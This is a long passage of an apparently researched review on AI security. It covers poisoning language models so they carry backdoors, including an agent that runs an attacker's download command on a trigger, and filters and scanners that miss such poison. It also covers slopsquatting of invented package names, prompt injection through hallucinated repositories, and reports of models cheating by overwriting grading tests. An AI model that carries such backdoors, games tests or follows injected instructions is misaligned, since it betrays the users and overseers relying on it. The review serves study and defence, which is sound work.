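Other research does show that a model can act on claims it has met only in documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented documents that treated false statements as true. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F, used the figure when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, and kept to it when another model argued against it. The models adopted statements that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, much less firmly. A rule about which script belongs to which folder contradicts nothing else the model has learned, so it should be easy to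 plant. But the models in the study had already been through post-training before this fine-tuning, so the results provide little evidence about whether such a belief would survive post-training.

Another group at Anthropic did test whether such an effect survives post-training, and its results are less favourable to the explanation. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues gave pretrained models about 150 million tokens of documents claiming that Claude tends to cheat to score well on its tasks. The documents discussed the cheating without demonstrating it. In one model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.1% to 7.2%. After realistic post-training, a much weaker effect remained, but the rise in the most blatant behaviour, overwriting the tests that grade the model's code, disappeared.

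Graf and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the gap between designs. In their experiments on company preferences, they compared poison formatted as labelled conversations with the same text without the labels. At 0.1% of tokens, both shifted the pretrained models' preferences by 17 to 21 percentage points. After clean instruction tuning, the labelled version still shifted the largest model's preferences by 2.6 points, while the unlabelled version had no effect. The claim that one company makes better aircraft than another is also a kind of belief, so writing a belief in plain prose is evidently not enough to make it survive later training. However, the unlabelled text still consisted of questions followed by answers, which makes it closer to an imitated conversation than to a rule placed inside a programmer's note.

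### What clean training removes

Poisoned text that imitates conversations can still affect a model after post-training when the behaviour it teaches is simpler. Hu and colleagues took the method from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). In that study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion weights, then put the models through clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four attacks still worked afterwards. One trigger made the finished chatbots produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Another made them repeat their prompts, which could expose private text. The third attack used no trigger and shifted their answers to factual and product comparisons.

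The fourth attack, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably last. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, so it may have overwritten the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour, since the trigger often made them produce incoherent text.

The effect of DPO fits the first of these readings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO switched off a backdoor planted among a model's refusal examples. That study and the one by Hu and colleagues took their preference pairs from the same public collection, in which people compare answers for harmlessness. Those pairs bear directly on refusals but are unrelated to installing software, which is probably why DPO switched off one backdoor and not the other. If so, a developer could not rely on general safety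 training to remove a backdoor from an agent.

### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues tested how little poison was needed by reducing the number of poisoned documents for the 4-billion-weight model, using stated rules and the rare string. They ran each dose once. After all post-training, the backdoor's Pass@32 was 20.0% with the full half a million documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. The 1.4% corresponds to 14 of 1,000 requests, and about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The same model never produced the command on those tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was present but very weak. The team attributes the higher score at the lower dose to chance.

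In five further runs, 250 documents had no effect at any model size or with either trigger. The file path trigger worked well at the full dose, but with 2,500 documents it had no effect in the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-weight agents. No run tested the file path with 2,500 documents at 4 billion weights.

In one exception to the pattern, a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus of 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare string. Models of the same size averaged 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in the full corpus. The smaller amount of clean text may have helped the attack, or the seed may have been lucky. Single runs aren't enough to tell which, or to show whether this backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents, as simpler backdoors do.

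Document length partly explains why these results differ from those of Souly and colleagues, who needed 250 documents for a gibberish backdoor. Those 250 documents held 420,000 tokens, while 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' much shorter ones held about 500,000. Similar amounts of poisoned text therefore produced a dependable gibberish backdoor in one study and a barely detectable command backdoor in the other.

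Post-training can't account for all of the rest. Souly and colleagues measured their models straight after pretraining, but Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning and DPO with a million tokens of poison, 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many poisoned tokens in their 50,000-document run and got 0.8%. Learning to reproduce an exact command and address in answer to an unrelated request, as this attack requires, seems to take far more text than learning to produce gibberish.

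The full dose of half a million documents would also be hard to deliver. At Graf and colleagues' estimated inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker who relied on web comments would have to try about 385 million pages, or about 13 million after skipping pages without comments. For 2,500 documents, the figures are about 1.9 million and 63,000. Stated rules look like ordinary technical writing, however, so data filters have little to detect. Checking commands before they run looks more promising, since a check can stop a suspicious download without anyone knowing the trigger.

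### Larger models, other commands and mid-training

The largest model in the study had 4 billion weights, and frontier models are orders of magnitude bigger. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite trend in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After instruction tuning, the smallest kept about 40% of the planted preference, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Both trends may be real, because the studies planted different behaviours and their size ranges barely overlap, but together they make any forecast for a frontier model uncertain.

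Many developers now add a mid-training phase, between pretraining and post-training, that gives extra weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues did not include one. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' German-switching experiment, so mid-training might weaken this one too, but nobody has tested that.

The payload was also a fixed string, with the same command and address every time. That is about the easiest version of this attack for a model to learn, because it can memorize the string, and the easiest for a defender to search for once somebody has seen it. A more capable attacker might want a command adapted to the machine the agent is working on, or a coding agent that adds a subtle flaw to each program it edits. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could instil such behaviour as durably.

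## What data filters and model scans catch

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences against poisoning by when they act. To stop a backdoor like the one in Hu and colleagues' command-line agent, a developer can remove suspicious data before training or limit how much suspicious samples change the weights during training. After training, anyone with access to the weights can examine the model.

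### Before, during and after training

The first defence before training is provenance, a record of where each document came from and who could have changed it. Some dataset maintainers now publish hashes, but these only reveal changes made after publication. Deduplication software then deletes copies and near-copies, so an attacker gains little by posting one page a thousand times. Finally, filters score each remaining document using word counts, a small classifier or a language model, and drop those with the worst scores.

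Deduplication and filters work best on poison that is repetitive or strange, so they are less likely to catch text that states a rule than text that imitates a conversation. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the provenance of pretraining text as part of an agent's security.

During training, a developer can give less weight to samples that look unreliable, or trace a bad behaviour back to the examples that taught it and retrain without them. *Concept Influence* (2026) tested such tracing on a model with a backdoor by comparing the model's internal features before and after it learned the backdoor, then using the new features to rank the training examples. The ranking scored 0.946, where 1 means every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. Such scores tend to fall as poisoned examples become rarer. The analyst doesn't need to know what the backdoor looks like, but does need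 the training data and a model that has already learned from it.

After training, a defender can search the model for triggers, ask it questions, or monitor its internal activity while it runs. People who download a finished model can usually do only these checks, because they never see the training data.

### One filter and a billion documents

Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 2,500 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean documents (its false positive rate).

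| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 2,500 | 999,997,500 |
| Discarded | 2,475 | about 1 million |
| Kept | 25 | about 999 million |

Only about one discarded document in 405 is poisoned. If the developer deletes everything the filter flags, the false alarms matter little, since the loss is a thousandth of the corpus, unless they fall mostly on one subject. For example, a filter that tends to flag download commands would remove much of the text from which a command-line agent learns to do its job.

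Checking the flagged documents by hand, at a minute each, would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the flagged set to about 2,450 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, but only if the two filters made their mistakes independently. In practice, both would probably misclassify the same unusual documents.

The 25 remaining poisoned documents are a tenth of the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor, so this filter would probably have stopped that attack. An attacker could respond by placing more poison, but 25,000 documents would have to reach the filter for 250 to survive. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages, compared with 190,000 without the filter.

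All of this depends on the 99%. If the filter's recall were 6%, 2,350 poisoned documents would remain.

### Poison that filters do not recognize

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found recall that low. Their poisoned fine-tuning data gives a model a hidden preference for a chosen subject (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom). The examples look like ordinary requests with short answers. The team trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on them, then asked each model in 50 different ways to name a favourite and counted how often it named the chosen subject. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

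The team lists eleven data-level defences, including a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. Two filters, one based on word frequencies and one on a language model acting as judge, each came in a realistic version and an "oracle" version with help that no real defender would have. The team gave the oracle judge the subject, a description of the attack and sample texts. Another defence used a language model to paraphrase every answer. Four more looked for outliers in numerical representations of the text, and the last was a classifier that the team had trained on the poison.

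The word-frequency and judge filters caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned samples, and they flagged clean samples at similar rates. Yet both filters caught every sample of an older backdoor that relies on an odd trigger word.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the subject after training on what each defence left.

| Subject | Random deletion (control) | Oracle judge | Paraphrasing | Classifier trained on the poison |
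|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The oracle judge lowered the average from about 60% to 50%, and paraphrasing lowered it to 33%. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge, but paraphrasing made a real improvement, though it still left the model with a strong planted preference. Individual results are less reliable than these averages, because with only 50 questions a ten-point difference could easily be chance. The four outlier detectors did little, leaving rates between 30% and 82%.

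Recall measured on one kind of poison is a poor predictor of recall on another. A developer can test a filter only on attacks that somebody has already described, and a filter that catches all of them may still give almost no protection against a new one.

The attack has limits. In the main experiments, the team poisoned every sample, so an attacker would have to supply the whole dataset. When the team mixed in clean data, success depended on the proportion of poisoned samples, not their number. 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for their backdoors. Combining data from several suppliers should therefore weaken this attack, though it would do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of examples. The team planted a preference and did not test whether the method can teach an agent to take an action.

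The researchers also built a version with a trigger, in which models favoured Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. Like the plain version, it survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing. When the researchers asked models directly about their preferences, a GPT-5 judge reported a problem in every evaluation of the plain pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The judge did much worse on models with the trigger.

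### Training choices that weaken poison

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary training choices affect poisoning but did not test filters or scanners. Their poison makes a model insert a chosen item, such as a year or a country, into its responses to one kind of writing task, with no special trigger. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, inserted the item more than 70% of the time. Scores on three standard benchmarks moved by an average of one percentage point, so a routine capability test would not have exposed the poison.

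Developers often fine-tune a model to predict only the answers in its training data, not the instructions. When Sun and colleagues trained on the instructions too, average attack success on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They suggest that including the instructions spreads the training signal over more tokens.

The difference was larger between full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Average success was 4.7% with full fine-tuning and 43.1% with LoRA. Sun and colleagues again attribute the gap to dilution, but their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher. Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate alone makes a model need more poisoned examples, so the rate may explain much of the gap. Settings that make a model learn less from ten poisoned examples presumably also reduce what it learns from ten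 good ones.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the finished model

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's files (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). They assume no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it activates, but they do assume that the model learned the backdoor in supervised fine-tuning. They focus on triggers that are fixed phrases.

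The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and has it continue the text under 510 sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique biologists apply to DNA sequences.

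It then puts each candidate string x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement).

The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate x while processing the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and agreement measures the probability the model still gives its normal answer. All three tend to be low when x is a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt and then produces an unusual answer with high confidence.

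Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It reports a backdoor if one of them makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in the model's code. This last step requires some idea of what bad behaviour looks like, so a defender worried about other payloads would have to add a test for them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat a fixed hostile sentence (88%) and five of the six that write insecure code. For three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the scanner selected part of the hostile sentence instead of the trigger. For the other two, the strings it selected did not include the trigger.

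The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. Base rates also matter, as they do for documents. If 100 models in a repository of 100,000 had backdoors, a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would find 88 of them and wrongly flag 999 clean models.

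### Backdoors that scanners miss

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists several limitations of its scanner. The scanner can't examine a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify a model. The team has not tested it on models that take images, which screen-reading agents depend on. Fragments of a trigger often set off a backdoor, which makes the backdoor easier to find, but an attacker could train the model further to respond only to the exact phrase.

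The scanner has also not been tested on backdoors planted through pretraining text. Poisoned examples made up about half of the fine-tuning data in Bullwinkel and colleagues' own models, which should encourage memorization, but only 0.1% of the pretraining tokens in Hu and colleagues' main experiments. The stated rules also never appeared in a chat format, so a prompt made of chat markers may not make the model reproduce them.

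In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorization. Their alternative compares the suspect with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. One of their backdoors responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference, the ranking scored 0.78 for that backdoor, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.18. For a backdoor triggered by a literal string, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The method relies on test prompts that are close in meaning to the trigger, and an arbitrary string has few of those. They chose a few such prompt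 groups by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

A defender who knows which behaviour to look for can try candidate triggers one by one. *ToxScreen* did this with about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had put it in the pool. Trying every token in a model's vocabulary is feasible, but the 24,000-token pool yields about 8 × 10²¹ five-token phrases, too many to try. Many tokens other than the trigger also produced the behaviour, including 97% of the random candidates on one model. The researchers could screen out most of these false alarms by also measuring how closely the model's internal signal for the behaviour depends on the prompt and the weights together, because planted triggers weakened that dependence more than most false alarms did.

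Triggers defined by their meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. Although they already knew what the backdoor would do, their tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The file-path trigger in Hu and colleagues' agent might be easier to find because all its variants share one company name.

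*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that it may be possible to catch a model as it misbehaves without knowing the trigger. It cites experiments in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity distinguished imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly. However, the experiments used controlled models, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train the backdoor to evade it. A business that rents its model through an online service usually can't see the internal activity, but it can check the model's output, for example by comparing medical answers with a knowledge graph or inspecting a command before it runs.

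## Software packages that language models invent

Attackers can exploit a coding model without poisoning any data. Programmers build software from packages, bundles of reusable code that they install by name from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent and publish malicious code under them. A developer or agent that follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code, which can run immediately. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real names.

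### The first large measurement

For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. They presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. About half of their prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

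The models produced 576,000 code samples. The team collected package names from the install commands in the samples, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 19.7% were missing from the registries' lists of January 2024, including 205,474 different invented names. Invented names made up 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

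Few of the invented names were misspellings of real ones. Among the Python names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real package's name, and nearly half differed from the closest one by six characters or more. A tool that looks for misspellings would miss most of them. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the models had recommended for Python.

### Why repetition makes the attack practical

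An attacker has to register an invented name before the victim's model produces it, and can't see the victim's prompt, so the attack depends on models repeating the names they invent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find names worth registering by asking the same question a few times.

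Restricting models to their more probable words did not lower the rate of invented package names. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer rather than a result of random sampling.

However, the test repeated identical prompts, while real developers word their questions differently. Also, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models, so an attacker would usually have to choose which model's users to target. Newer measurements are more worrying on both points.

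### Models of 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, once each, and in November checked the names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
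| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The rates are close to those of the commercial models of 2024, and the one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now has about the same rate as the others. The comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements instead of asking the models for lists. Earlier versions of the study gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, which news reports still quote. Churilov has withdrawn those rates, partly because they counted correct import statements as invented packages when the module name differed from the package name.

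Small open models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models. One of them, with 1.5 billion parameters, invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named, or 48%.

The five models in Churilov's study shared 104 invented package names. These names make up under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the study but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each came up about five times per model on average. Since each model received each prompt only once, most of these repeats probably came from different prompts. Outsiders can't register some of the names, but someone who registered an available one could reach users of all five models.

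Churilov did not test agents that search for packages before recommending them, and such agents may invent fewer.

### Researchers' tests and real attacks

Researchers have shown that software will download packages registered under names that language models invented. *幽靈依賴* ("Phantom Dependencies"; 張, 2026) describes a January 2026 test by Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido. Coding agents kept writing the name react-codeshift, a blend of two real package names, into their code. Eriksen registered it on npm, and within weeks 237 GitHub repositories had downloaded the package.

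In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly, using code repositories instead of packages. A user who asks an agent to download a repository usually gives only its name, so the model has to supply the owner. Models invented the owner for 92% of recent trending repositories. The researchers registered some of the invented addresses and put instructions there for the agent to follow, which turned the hallucination into a prompt injection. The coding assistant Windsurf fetched their repository in all 20 attempts and carried out the instructions in 13. Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, fetched it in 7 of 20 and carried out the instructions in 5. An invented package can be easier to exploit, because its code can run on installation whether or not the model follows instructions.

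There is less evidence of real attacks. Somebody registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder that its publisher described as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the experiment, some of it before 2026. The registries had already removed those packages. None of this shows that the attackers chose the names because models invent them.

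Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from the end of April until November 2026, which allowed a rough test of whether attackers use such lists. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while two of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. The groups were so small that the study could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive that held it had only 20 downloads.

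Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes a near miss at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malware. Softjourn requires its engineers to check any package an AI suggests, and the engineer who checked this one found a repository that was only days old, with almost no downloads, and did not install the package.

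In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links the campaign to hallucination because the package names were plausible in the way that invented names are. This is weaker evidence than a match with names that models had actually produced.

Attackers can also steer models towards packages that do exist. 張 describes PromptMink, a campaign by a group linked to North Korea that began in September 2025. The group publishes useful-looking packages that depend on malicious ones, and writes their documentation so that language models will recommend them. This is closer to data poisoning than to slopsquatting, because the attacker supplies the false information.

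### Why models invent names

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations first to the statistics of pretraining and then to the way developers grade models. The statistical part compares generating statements with classifying them. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of random plausible errors, and a classifier has to tell them apart. A language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

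error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid answers to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. For a birthday, E is 364, so V/E is tiny. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. When both terms are small, a model that misclassifies 10% of the test statements will produce errors at least about 20% of the time. To generate only valid statements, a model must, in effect, already be able to recognize invalid ones.

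Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They build on Alan Turing's estimate that, in a large sample, the share of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

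Package names are partly arbitrary in this sense. The Python tool for extracting tables from PDF files is called tabula-py, and a model can't tell from the tool's function that the name isn't just tabula. The theory predicts more errors on packages that the training text seldom mentions. In line with this, all 16 models that Spracklen and colleagues tested invented names more often for Python questions about recent topics.

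But rarity may not explain the names that every model invents. Kalai and colleagues' proof assumes that the training text has no errors, although they note that real text has many and that models repeat them. Churilov suspects that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that several companies' models learn the name from the same pages. If so, a model could have seen the wrong name many times.

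### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it does not know a name. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

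They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2). A model that answers and is right with probability p then scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average.

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 | Score for "I don't know" |
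|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Without the penalty for wrong answers, a model should name a package even when the name is probably wrong, but with the penalty it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

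Training can make a model more likely to say "I don't know", and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* holds that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. The main objection is that a model never decides whether to answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that it only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce some. This describes the mechanism correctly, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, so a model can abstain and still produce output.

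Models seem to have some usable information about their own errors, which weakens the objection. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models package names and asked whether each was valid. Three of the models were more than 75% accurate on names from their own output.

It is less clear how much of the problem comes from grading and how much from missing knowledge. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. This fits the explanation that grading rewards invention, but Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it wasn't. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might show the same increase. Settling the question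 would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### Checks before installation

The simplest defence, checking that a package exists before installing it, gives no protection against slopsquatting. The check passes once an attacker has registered the name, and before that the installation would fail anyway. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of packages invented by models, and all four existed on PyPI. One was tabula, which formats text tables, has nothing to do with PDF files and was last updated in 2012.

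*Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model could not have learned about it in training. An agent could apply this stricter check before installing anything. It would catch a name that an attacker registered after the cutoff, but it would also block every legitimate package released since then.

An allow-list limits installation to packages that someone has approved. Spracklen and colleagues consider this better than an existence check but "blunt and reactive", because someone has to keep the list up to date. PyPI had about 857,000 names in July 2026, so a list of its 20,000 most popular packages would leave out more than 97% of them. Such a list may suit a company whose programmers use a few hundred packages, but it would often stop an agent that works on unfamiliar code.

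The registries can also refuse names. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 Python names that all five models had invented, the team replied that its existing rules left only 41 of them open to registration. Refusing names protects every user, but only against names that somebody has reported or that the rules already cover.

Pinning records the exact version of each package in a project, often with a hash of its contents, so that a later installation can't silently fetch something else. This guards against changes to packages that a developer has already chosen. If an agent adds and pins an invented package whose name an attacker has registered, later installations will fetch the same malware.

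A waiting period blocks packages younger than, for example, two weeks, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware. It would have stopped the installation at Softjourn, where the repository was days old. An attacker can get around the rule by registering a harmless package early and adding malware after the period ends, unless the rule also applies to new versions. Waiting periods delay access to new packages and, if they cover versions, to urgent security fixes. Spracklen and colleagues measured neither pinning nor waiting periods, so the argument for them is based on reasoning about how the attack works.

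### Changing what the model suggests

Spracklen and colleagues tested defences that act on the model. In retrieval, software looks up real packages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. In self-checking, the model checks its own suggestions and tries again, up to five times, if it rejects one. The team also fine-tuned the models on their earlier answers with the invented names removed. The table gives the share of invented packages under each defence.

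| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models worse at programming. CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, which is too large a loss to justify any gain in security.

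Retrieval also lowered the Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Self-refinement lowered it to 19.0%, little better than the 19.3% from always choosing the most probable token. Some methods that change how a model picks its tokens raised the rate, one of them to 32.3%.

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because that model accepted most names as valid. A more accurate model can still reject more real names than invented ones. Suppose a model invents 5% of its package names and judges 89% of both real and invented names correctly, roughly GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on its own output. In 1,000 names, it would reject about 45 of the 50 invented ones and about 105 of the 950 real ones, so about 70% of the names it rejected would be real packages.

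Self-checking does have one advantage over a registry lookup. The model classifies a name based on its training, so registering the name afterwards does not make it look valid. Instead of automatically discarding a rejected name, an agent could have a person inspect the package, as Softjourn's engineer did. At the rates in this example, a person would have to inspect about 150 of every 1,000 suggestions, and five invented packages would still get through.

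## False medical facts planted in training data and in prompts

Language models invent falsehoods, such as fake package names, but they also repeat falsehoods that people have given them. Suppose a hospital assistant advises a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The model may have learned this from false articles in its training text, or the claim may be in a discharge note that somebody pasted into the prompt. The patient sees the same confident advice in both cases. A warning in the prompt may well stop the model from repeating the note's claim, but it doesn't correct what the model learned in training.

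### Misinformation in the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put false medical articles into The Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical literature from PubMed. They used AI to generate 150,000 articles of misinformation within 24 hours. Their main result, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, which took 2,000 articles, led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content".

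The quoted 4.8% could mean percentage points or a relative increase. If a clean model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, the poisoned model's rate would be 24.8% in the first case and about 21% in the second. Either effect is modest, but the poisoning needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about vaccines. The training scale was also modest. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, 100 billion tokens suit a model with about 5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has.

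*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that poisoning did not change the models' scores on language benchmarks. NYU Langone, where the research took place, says that common benchmarks for medical models also could not detect it. A likely reason is that benchmarks spread their questions over many subjects, so learning a few false claims about vaccines changes very few of a model's answers.

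In a later experiment, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) separated the effect of false content from the effect of extra training. They trained one copy of a model with 9 billion weights on false statements about the spleen, and another copy on true statements in the same format. On 14,042 general-knowledge questions, the copy trained on false statements scored 8.0 percentage points below the original model but only 0.2 points below the copy trained on true ones. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the additional training, and a developer who noticed it would have had no reason to suspect the content.

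### One invented detail in a prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, put false medical facts in prompts without altering the models. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes how they wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test, and submitted them to six models. They counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, and as a pass if it expressed doubt, flagged a possible error or left the detail out.

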